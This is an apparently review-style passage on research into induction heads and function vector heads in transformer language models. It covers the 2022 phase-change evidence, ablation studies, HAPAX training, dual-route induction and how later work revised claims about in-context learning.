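They saved 200 evenly spaced snapshots of each small model, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, at intervals that doubled each time. Most of the full-scale models have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window. Two changes that occur between the same pair of snapshots could be more than a billion tokens apart.

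A common cause could also explain the coincidence. Perhaps this is when a model first learns to use the output of a head in one layer as input to a head in a later layer. That would allow induction heads to form, along with many other multi-head circuits, and those other circuits could cause much of the improvement.

The mechanism behind in-context learning may change after the window even though the score stays constant. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving throughout training, so it gets harder for predictions at the 500th to stay ahead by the same amount, and this may require new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their case stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training.

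### Smeared keys

To go beyond coincidence, they changed the architecture so that induction heads would form more easily. Olsson and colleagues built into every head *h* the one-position shift that a previous-token head normally provides:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $k_j^h$ is the head's key at position *j*. The model learns the number $\alpha^h$ during training, and the function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 1, the head is an ordinary head, and when it is 0, every position carries the key of the position before it. In the text A B C A, the B at position 2 would then carry the key of A, so a head at the second A could find B directly, using only one layer.

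If induction heads are the main mechanism, a one-layer model with these "smeared" keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier than usual. If they are just one of several major contributors, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction. One-layer models with smeared keys became much better at using context, and two-layer models did so earlier than their ordinary counterparts. (The paper's text also mentions larger models, but Olsson and colleagues presented these experiments only for one and two layers.)

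This is better evidence than the phase change alone, because the experimenters changed the proposed cause and the effect changed too. But smeared keys help any head that needs to know what came just before a token, such as one that looks for whatever follows "Mr", so the experiment can't separate induction from these other uses. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and accepted that large models might have others.

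### Removing heads

The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablation. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. They repeated this for the small models throughout training.

In the main version of the experiment, they first ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head removed, forcing all the other heads to attend to the same places as before. This removes the head's contribution to the content that later heads pass on, but keeps its influence on where they attend. In an attention-only model, the procedure amounts to subtracting every term that contains the head from the logits (apart from a rescaling step), which makes the result easy to interpret. But a previous-token head matters to induction mainly because it affects where the induction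 head attends. This version of the experiment preserves that effect, so the main results understate the role of previous-token heads.

From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues also compared the effects of an ablation with those of the phase change, token by token, and found that removing an induction head tended to undo what the phase change had done.

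Removing most of the other heads *increased* the token-loss difference. The increase comes from how the measure works and doesn't show that the model got better at learning from context. Suppose a head helps with ordinary prediction, and removing it raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.4 nats. At the 500th token, the model can make up for some of the damage by copying from the context, so the loss rises only from 2.6 to 2.8. The token-loss difference rises from 0.4 to 0.6, although the model is worse at both positions.

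The small models with MLP layers are harder to interpret because an MLP layer can combine the outputs of several heads, so in-context learning is no longer a simple sum of what each head adds. As with ablation generally, a later MLP layer may fail merely because its input is unusual, or it may still work reasonably well using another head's output. Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations in these models only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning.

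They also could not explain some of their results. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Late in training, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head that was not an induction head, yet removing it looked much like reversing the phase change.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models. It estimates that the compute needed to test every head grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. Going from 13 million parameters to 13 billion would therefore take about 10,000 times as much compute. The omission is understandable, but it means that the strongest method was not used on the models the hypothesis is mostly about.

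### Three heads in the largest model

For the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues offered examples instead. They picked out three heads that pass the behavioural test on random tokens and looked at what else these heads do:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score | Behaviour on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 | Continues repeated names, phrases and sentences |
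| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 | Attends to the word in another language that should come next |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 | Attends to earlier examples of the same category |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested the translation head on a sentence about a temple in English, French and German. As the model processed one version, the head's attention moved along an earlier version, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. The head did not always directly raise the logit of the right word, which fits its low copying score. Overall, though, its direct effect favoured the correct translation.

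"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests the pattern-matching head on a small toy task. Each line of the prompt names a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number set by the two categories. A month with an animal is 0, a month with a fruit is 1, a colour with an animal is 2, and a colour with a fruit is 3. To predict the number after "January bird", the head attended mainly to a line such as "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word with the query. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places, while about a quarter of the earlier lines would belong to the right category by chance.

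Each of these heads does both literal copying and more abstract matching. Olsson and colleagues suggested two explanations. The head might run one general algorithm, with copying as a special case, just as repeating an English sentence is a special case of translation. Or it might copy literally when it reads the tokens directly, and match more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers.

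The examples don't show how common such heads are. Olsson and colleagues called them anecdotal and rated this part of the case as "plausibility". They didn't test whether the model could still translate with the translation head removed, so the model may rely on other components to translate, even though the head's behavior looks like translation.

### From the mechanism to larger models

The next argument needs almost no experimental evidence. An induction head finds earlier cases that resemble the present one and predicts that the same thing will follow. A longer text contains more earlier cases, so the head should become more useful as the text goes on, and token-loss difference measures this kind of improvement. Induction heads therefore almost certainly contribute something to in-context learning in both small and large models, but the argument doesn't show how much.

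Eliminating alternatives strengthens the case for induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The only other serious explanation for the large gain in in-context learning is simple copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and don't show the gain.

The known mechanism could also extend to fuzzy matching. If earlier layers gave "largest" and "größte" similar vectors, the comparison that the two-layer circuit uses to find identical tokens would match these two as well. Olsson and colleagues could not confirm that large models do this, because they had no way to take apart a circuit that includes MLP layers. They wrote that they were "not yet able to prove mechanistically" that induction heads work this way in general.

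Their last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Both go through the phase change at a similar point, gain similar amounts of token-loss difference and form induction heads. They asked where the switch would occur if large models used a different mechanism, and why the measurements show no sign of it.

The paper's own appendix contains some signs that the internals of large models are not simply those of small ones repeated, though none of them refutes the hypothesis. In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, where their output goes straight into the prediction. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them form in the first half of the network, so many later layers can still process their output. Models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads that find the right earlier token but then lower its logit. Nanda later connected such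 "anti-induction" heads, in a reading list, with copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that the model is about to repeat.

Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that other kinds of composition form during the same phase change. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 ways to pair a head in the first layer with one in the second. The 40-layer model has 40 heads per layer, which gives about 1.25 million pairs of heads in different layers. Most of these pairs presumably do nothing interesting, but the larger model has room for many circuits that would not fit in a small one. Above some size, these circuits might account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. The measurements on the large models could not rule this out, since the bump in the loss and the rise in token-loss difference would look the same either way.

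### How they graded the evidence

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence, with separate grades for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it. The table gives the strongest evidence for each case:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
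| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades seem fair for the small models. "Medium" looks generous for the majority claim in large models, because that claim relies on snapshots taken at wide intervals and a common cause would produce the same correlation.

Olsson and colleagues also listed outside experiments that seemed to conflict with the hypothesis. In one, by O'Connor and Andreas, deleting every word except the nouns from the context could improve a model's loss. An induction head depends on which token follows which, so deleting the other words should make the loss worse. Olsson and colleagues replied that the improvement occurred only when the experimenters retrained the models on the altered text, and that the differences were small enough for variation between runs to matter.

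Two outside researchers commented on the paper when it appeared. Redwood Research ran tests on two-layer models, and Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, applied the behavioural definition to the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. He found candidate induction heads, mostly from the middle layers on. This supports the claim that induction heads exist in many models, but that part of the paper's case was not in doubt.

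### A score that hardly depends on size

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in nearly every model with more than one layer. It is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues considered this one of their stranger findings and could not fully explain it.

They first checked whether the result depended on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens. Their models could process up to 8,192 tokens, although the standard score used excerpts of 512, so they compared the loss at the last position with the loss at various earlier ones. The difference still varied only slightly with model size, and for some choices of earlier position the small models did slightly better.

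Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes improve by roughly the same amount. If a small model's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 nats and a large model's from 2.5 to 2.1, both score 0.4, because the subtraction removes the large model's 1.5-nat advantage.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that a gain of 0.4 nats is a greater achievement for a large model, because it already gets the easy predictions right, so the gain must come from harder ones. That may well be part of the answer, but the growing ability and the growing difficulty would have to cancel almost exactly across a thousandfold range of model sizes, and they admitted that they didn't know why this should happen.

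The score puts a two-layer network level with a 13-billion-parameter model, which should have raised more doubt about the score. In-context learning became a major topic because GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples, and some abilities, such as arithmetic, appear only in larger models. The score can't be measuring that kind of ability. Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy may both rise as a model trains, but that doesn't make one a good substitute for the other when comparing models. A simpler explanation is that the score mostly measures something small and large models do about equally well, and copying repeated text is an obvious candidate.

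Later measurements support this reading. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training data by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens and copying. In a normally trained model with one billion parameters, token-loss difference showed the familiar sudden jump. The jump disappeared when they used only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th.

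This also weakens the extrapolation from small models to large ones. The equal scores were part of the evidence that nothing important changes with size. If the score mostly measures copying, equal scores suggest that small and large models gain about the same amount from copying, but they don't show what else the large models do with their context.

The score can also vary among models of a given size. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a standard three-billion-parameter model with two variants. They trained one by starting with a shallow network and repeatedly duplicating layers, while the other runs the same block of layers twice. Both variants had a larger token-loss difference than the standard model. Yet the looped model, which has fewer distinct layers, predicted worse than the standard model even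 at the end of the text. Its difference was larger partly because its early predictions were worse. Both variants also solved more mathematical word problems from a few examples, so the token-loss difference and few-shot performance rose together. Kapl and colleagues nevertheless treat them as "related but distinct measurements" and report the loss itself alongside the difference.

### What the paper claimed and how others cite it

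In their abstract, Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect" and wrote that induction heads "might" be the mechanism for most in-context learning. They published partly to encourage other researchers to report indirect evidence before it is conclusive. They made somewhat stronger claims in the body of the paper, where they called the overall case "relatively strong, though not conclusive" and left "might" out of the heading above their six arguments.

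Nanda describes in-context learning in terms closer to the paper's original measure than many who cite the paper do. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained it as using text from far back in the prompt to predict the next token, and called induction heads "a big part of the reason" that models can do this. His reading list still describes the circuit as crucial to in-context learning, but adds that he thinks nothing important in the field has properly built on the paper.

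Yin and Steinhardt cite the paper by Olsson and colleagues as one source of a "prevailing view" that induction heads are the key mechanism for few-shot learning. They dispute this view and favour function vector heads instead. Olsson and colleagues looked at a couple of few-shot examples but did not measure how few-shot accuracy depends on induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt also describe the original evidence as coming from attention-only models with one to three layers, which leaves out most of the 34 models in the study.

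*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces circuits back to the training data that shaped them, understates the earlier evidence. It says prior work on the link "largely relied on observations", although that work included the ablations and the smeared-key experiment. It also alters the score, comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50. That average includes the first ten tokens, where large and small models differ most, so its values are not comparable with the original 0.4 nats.

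Later papers have often dropped the 2022 paper's hedges as well. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads "are the primary mechanism underlying ICL [in-context learning] in Transformers". They had concluded this only for small attention-only models. They only hypothesized it for transformers in general, and they had not tested it by removing heads from the large models.

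## What later tests upheld and what they revised

Later researchers ablated heads in models with billions of parameters and mostly measured few-shot accuracy instead of token-loss difference. They also had a second candidate to test, the function vector head.

### Function vector heads

Suppose a prompt reads "hot: cold, big: small, fast:". To answer "slow", a model must infer that the task is to give opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues and, independently, Roee Hendel and colleagues found that models form an internal vector that represents the task. Todd's team extracted this vector, which they called a function vector, from the outputs of a small set of attention heads. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model give antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them.

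To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt shuffle the answers in the prompt, giving for example "hot: small, big: cold, fast:". The examples no longer reveal the task, so the probability of "slow" falls. They then overwrite one head's output $a$ with its average $\bar a$ over correctly labelled prompts for the same task. The head's function vector score is the probability this recovers:

$$S_{FV}(a) = P\bigl(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a\bigr) - P\bigl(y \mid \tilde p\bigr)$$

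Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $y$ is the right answer. If the replacement raises the probability of "slow" from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. A function vector identifies the task but not the answer, so other parts of the model still have to apply it to "fast".

### Removing heads from twelve models

In February 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, defining each group as the top 2% of heads by the corresponding score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

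This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. Pythia 6.9B, one of the models, has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of a model's heads, starting with the highest induction scores. Removing the top 7% also removes any function vector head at the 93rd percentile of induction scores. In their first runs, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. As they removed more heads, the effect approached that of removing function vector heads, as we would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

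They then repeated the ablations "with exclusion", skipping any induction head in the top 2% by function vector score and any function vector head in the top 2% by induction score. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage to few-shot accuracy as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did a lot. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

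The order reversed for token-loss difference, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads over most of the range, in models above 345 million parameters, though their lead shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered noticeably more than random heads.

The comparison of few-shot accuracy slightly favors function vector heads, because their score selects heads for their effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score selects heads for where they attend on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, which guards against fitting the particular tasks. Still, heads that help with one set of few-shot tasks will probably help with another. The result for induction heads is more informative, because the method did not guarantee that it would be near the random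 baseline.

Exclusion also leaves intact any head that both copies and carries a task vector, so the experiment can't show which of the two makes such a head matter. It shows only that few-shot accuracy in the larger models hardly depends on heads that do induction and score low as function vector heads.

### An earlier result that pointed the other way

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reported nearly the opposite. They ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

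Most of their tasks were artificial. In one, the model sees strings of four letters labelled "Foo" if they repeat a pair, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they don't, and must label a new string. In another, it labels word pairs by category, with one label for a fruit and an animal, for example, and another for a piece of furniture and a profession. The experimenters made sure that a query such as "mango shark" never followed an example such as "mango monkey", so the model could not solve the task by finding the same word earlier in the prompt.

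They also ran attention knockout, a more precise intervention than removing a head. It stopped the head from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt and left the rest of its attention alone. The table gives accuracy in Llama-3-8B with ten examples, for interventions on 3% of heads. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Only the induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
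|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, first set | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, second set | 99.4 | 67.2 | 81.1 | 97.7 |

On the letter tasks, blocking the pattern caused more than 80% as much damage as removing the heads, so these heads seem to matter mostly because of induction. On the word pairs the figure was about 57%, so much of the heads' effect there comes from something else they do. In ordinary language tasks, removing induction heads lowered accuracy with examples nearly to the level without examples.

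Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their results differ from earlier ones. Earlier studies often used another measure, did not account for the correlation between induction heads and function vector heads, and sometimes tested only small models. The first and third reasons don't apply to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models larger than any of Yin and Steinhardt's. The second might, because Crosbie and Shutova did not control for function vector scores, so some of the heads they removed may also have been function vector heads. Attention knockout doesn't rule this out, because a function vector head that reads the task from the labels would also lose access to them.

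The confound is real but may not fully explain the damage. If Llama-3-8B resembles the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing 3% of its heads would leave most function vector heads in place. The confound could then explain all the damage only if removing a few heads with high scores on both measures caused it.

The tasks also differed. Yin and Steinhardt describe their tasks as ones where the target answer is not part of the prompt. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is "Foo" or "Bar", and both words appear in the prompt several times. A head that finds a similar earlier example and copies its label would do well on the Foo-and-Bar tasks and badly on Yin and Steinhardt's. The two results are therefore compatible if induction heads matter for few-shot tasks that copying can solve, and function vector heads matter for the rest. Running the exclusion test on the Foo-and-Bar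 tasks would show how much of the difference in results comes from the tasks and how much from the overlap.

### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads at eight points in the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

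Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. Induction heads may be an early version of function vector heads, a simple mechanism that training later replaces with a better one. Or these heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because their attention spreads over more uses. They prefer the first explanation because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. But some function vector heads never had a high induction score during training, which the first explanation does not account for.

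Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads formed. This fits the idea that induction provides an early, cruder form of few-shot learning, but the evidence is a coincidence in timing, the same kind of evidence that made the 2022 case hard to judge. Researchers have to intervene in training to find out whether function vector heads need induction heads as a starting point.

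### Copying tokens and copying words

Both accounts so far treat induction as copying one token at a time. That makes translation hard to explain, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words.

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that promote the token after next. Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and a prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and "w". Just before the second "w", a head that copies token by token should raise the probability of "w", while a head that has already fetched the whole word may also raise the probability of "ax". The researchers patched each head's output at this point into a prompt whose first half contained other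 tokens, and measured how much more likely "ax" became. When they did the same with strings of random tokens, the largest effects on the token after next were at least three times smaller, so the heads seem to carry meaningful units and not just a few tokens at once.

Concept induction heads also attend to a different part of a word than token induction heads do. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its token induction heads attend to the first piece of the word, while its concept induction heads attend to the last piece, where models tend to represent the meaning of the whole word.

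Feucht and colleagues then ablated each kind of head and tested the model on prompts with a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete. Removing concept induction heads hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Removing token induction heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense tokens but not its ability to do the tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can do it. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but the effect of removing token induction heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

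The name "dual-route" comes from the psychology of reading, where one route goes from letters to sounds and another directly to a word's meaning. Some patients with brain injuries lose the first route, and one such patient read CANARY as "parrot".

Language models make comparable errors after ablation. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b no longer copied a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". It wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, wrote a one-line expression intended to do the same thing. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because removing more could stop the copying altogether, so these examples illustrate paraphrasing but don't measure how often models do it.

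Concept induction scores and function vector scores are only weakly correlated overall, but in each of the two Llama models the same head ranks first on both. In translation, concept induction heads carry the word to be translated, while function vector heads carry the instruction. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

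This partly supports the 2022 hypothesis that a fuzzier form of induction could translate. Some heads do find the right word and copy its meaning, but they are mostly not the heads that copy random tokens, so the standard probe would tend to miss them. Some seem to do both, and in OLMo-2-7b some of the top concept heads started out as token copiers.

### Training a model not to copy

Ablation shows what a finished model depends on, but not whether the model needed induction heads to learn something else. In November 2025, Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a model with a loss that rewarded copying much less. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the model's prediction of the next token out of the loss whenever the current token and the next one have already occurred together earlier in the text. The model still reads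 those tokens. In their one-billion-parameter model, these omissions removed 31.7% of the training signal.

The first attempts used more direct methods and failed. Penalising the prefix-matching attention pattern lowered the scores, but the model could still copy random strings because it learned to fetch the token from a neighbouring position. Resetting the weights of any head that became an induction head left a small model with three times as many induction heads.

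Masking worked better. At the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained model at continuing repeated random tokens. Less training signal alone does not explain this drop, because after 5,000 steps a model with the same number of randomly chosen positions masked still got 93.5% right, almost the same as the normal model, while the HAPAX model got 13.3%.

Şahin and colleagues then compared the models on 34 abstractive tasks, where the model has to produce the answer and not find it in the prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may turn up among the examples anyway. They therefore also ran a version that excluded any example with the target answer. The figures are accuracies in percent with five examples:

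| Task | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| French to English | 11.0 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |

The HAPAX model's overall lead with the target excluded can be misleading. In the sentiment task, excluding the right label leaves only examples with wrong labels. The normal model then scores 2.7%, far below chance, presumably because it copies those labels. The HAPAX model does better partly because it lacks this tendency to copy. Tasks such as forming plurals give cleaner evidence because the exclusion changes nothing, and the HAPAX model did at least as well as the normal model on those too.

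The HAPAX model did much worse on tasks where the answer *is* in the prompt. Its performance at choosing the first of three listed words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. This fits the view that Crosbie and Shutova's tasks and Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require different mechanisms.

Function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and abstractive accuracy still depended on them. So this kind of few-shot learning does not require the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads, which the 2022 paper linked to in-context learning in general. Weak induction might still be necessary, because the HAPAX model kept some ability to copy, and one of its 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. A stricter version, which also masked pairs that only resembled earlier ones, suppressed copying further. Its abstractive accuracy was only 10.9%, possibly because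 masking more than half of all tokens removed too much useful training signal.

The accuracies are low throughout, and both models score near zero on some tasks, which limits how much a comparison can reveal. The main results come from one training run per condition. Two further runs, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, showed similar trends. The trend was also similar at 2.8 billion parameters, where HAPAX scored 25.2% and the normal model 23.0%.

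### More induction without better few-shot learning

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran the reverse experiment, encouraging copying by inserting short artificial snippets into the training text. Each snippet had 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens in the same or reverse order. Snippets preceded about half of the training examples at first, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters this way, using the same amount of compute as for comparison models that saw only natural text.

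The snippets made almost no difference on standard few-shot benchmarks. At one billion parameters, the best snippet-trained model scored 24.3% and the natural-text model 24.2%. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing one from a list, the natural-text model was clearly the best at that size. Natural-text models also predicted ordinary text better at every size.

Sabry and Belz conclude that a circuit can be present in a model without the model's behaviour depending on it. They tested for this dependence by removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At one billion parameters, the score on the simple tasks fell by 19.5% in the model trained on natural text and by 14.5% in the model trained with forward copies. At 0.13 billion parameters, the drops were 22.6% and 4.9%, respectively. They suggest that the forward copies produced several redundant induction heads,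 so removing some of them mattered less.

The distinction is useful, but the experiment supports it less clearly than Sabry and Belz's summary suggests. They write that the snippets "reliably" increase induction activity. At the two smaller sizes, models trained with the snippets did have induction heads in earlier layers, and slightly more of them. At one billion parameters, however, the natural-text model had higher early peaks and more heads with positive scores, 12 against 6. So at the only size where the models clearly differed in few-shot accuracy, the more accurate model also had stronger induction heads by these measures. The ablations are also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt's confound applies here too.

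Kapl and colleagues found a similar variation among three models of about three billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Removing the top induction heads harmed few-shot performance and the prediction of late tokens more in the looped model and the model grown by duplicating layers than in the standard model. Most of the grown model's strong induction heads came from heads that formed while the network was still shallow and were then copied into new layers. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on how it is built, and a result for one architecture may not hold for another of the same size.

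### The apparent conflict over training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, first posted in January 2026, seems to contradict this. It reports causal evidence that strengthening induction heads improves in-context learning and suppressing them worsens it.

The method estimates how much each training example helped a particular head form. For induction heads, the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as text with XML tags or LaTeX, and in one case a meaningless string of the same few letters repeated. The researchers then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, duplicating or deleting the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total. Induction heads formed earlier with duplication and later with deletion. Doing the same to random examples had little effect.

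*Mechanistic Data Attribution* measured in-context learning with a token-loss score on Wikipedia text, not few-shot accuracy. Its result therefore doesn't conflict with Yin and Steinhardt, who also found that token-loss difference depends on induction heads. It is also consistent with HAPAX, where suppressing copying ruined the token-loss difference but left abstractive accuracy about the same. The paper describes its result as in line with Crosbie and Shutova's, but they measured accuracy on tasks, which it did not.

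A smaller disagreement remains about models below 160 million parameters. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from these models changed token-loss difference no more than removing random heads, yet *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found a clear link between induction heads and token-loss difference. The different interventions may explain the conflict. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads, whereas *Mechanistic Data Attribution* added repetitive text to the training data. The added text trains the whole network, so it could improve copying by routes other than the tracked heads, and the paper acknowledges that hidden confounders are possible. Its experiment shows that the same data promote both induction heads and a better token-loss score, but not that the heads cause the better score.

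### Is the function vector head a finished explanation?

Function vector heads have replaced induction heads as the leading explanation of abstractive few-shot learning, but this category is also under revision. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they responded to the labels in the examples. Some heads, the "writers", promoted the right answer, while others, the "cancellers", worked against it. Removing the cancellers *raised* accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task, so a head that is sensitive to the task does not necessarily help the model perform it.

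It is also unclear how different function vectors are from induction. One proposal is that the heads behind them perform induction over abstract roles. In a list of triples such as "cat dog cat", the third item repeats the first, and a head could learn this rule, ABA, whatever the words are. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the idea in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. Without examples, the model followed the ABA rule in 1% of cases, and adding the function vector for the rule raised this to 86%. For a second rule, ABB, adding the function vector raised accuracy from 11% to 89%.

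The experimenters then kept the function vector in place and removed seven symbolic induction heads, which are thought to work out the abstract pattern. If the vector carries everything these heads normally contribute, removing them should make no difference. It made none on ABB, but accuracy on ABA fell to 65%. Removing nine other heads, which use the rule to retrieve the actual word, lowered accuracy much further, to 13% and 29%. So even in this toy task, the function vector is one step in a longer computation. If the first step in many tasks turns out to be a form of induction, the broadest reading of the 2022 hypothesis would be closer to the truth than the ablations suggest, though most of the heads involved would not be the ones the original probe identifies.

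### Where the claims about induction heads stand

| Status | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Models from two layers to tens of billions of parameters contain heads that match and copy on repeated random tokens | Olsson and colleagues; Crosbie and Shutova |
| Established | Copying arbitrary tokens depends on these heads | Feucht and colleagues |
| Established | Token-loss difference mainly reflects copying | Şahin and colleagues |
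| Revised | Induction heads account for most in-context learning: for few-shot tasks with new answers, function vector heads matter more, especially in larger models | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Revised | The same heads do literal and fuzzy copying: many models have largely separate heads for tokens and for words | Feucht and colleagues |
| Revised | The phase change marks the start of in-context learning in general: abstractive few-shot learning can develop without it | Şahin and colleagues |
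| Undecided | Whether function vector heads need at least weak induction heads in order to form | Yin and Steinhardt; Şahin and colleagues |
| Undecided | Whether function vector heads perform an abstract kind of induction | *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* |
| Undecided | What makes induction heads load-bearing in one model and redundant in another | Sabry and Belz; Kapl and colleagues |

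## What small training runs show about when the circuit forms

Ablation has not settled some questions about training, such as whether one circuit can form without another. To answer them, researchers have to change the training, and with a large model every change requires another full run. With small networks and synthetic data, they can alter one property of the data and retrain many times.

### Bursts, rare items and skewed frequencies

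Language models learn from examples in a prompt, though nobody trains them specifically to do so. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suspected that the ability comes from the statistics of language. Words come in bursts, so a surname that is rare overall may appear ten times on one page. A few words are also very common, while most are rare.

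They tested this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contains eight pictures, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture for the model to label. A character keeps the same label throughout training. In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth character also appears three times among the first eight, so the model can either recall the label from memory or copy it from the sequence. A second character also appears three times, so choosing the most common label doesn't work. In the other sequences the characters are random, and the model usually has to rely on memory.

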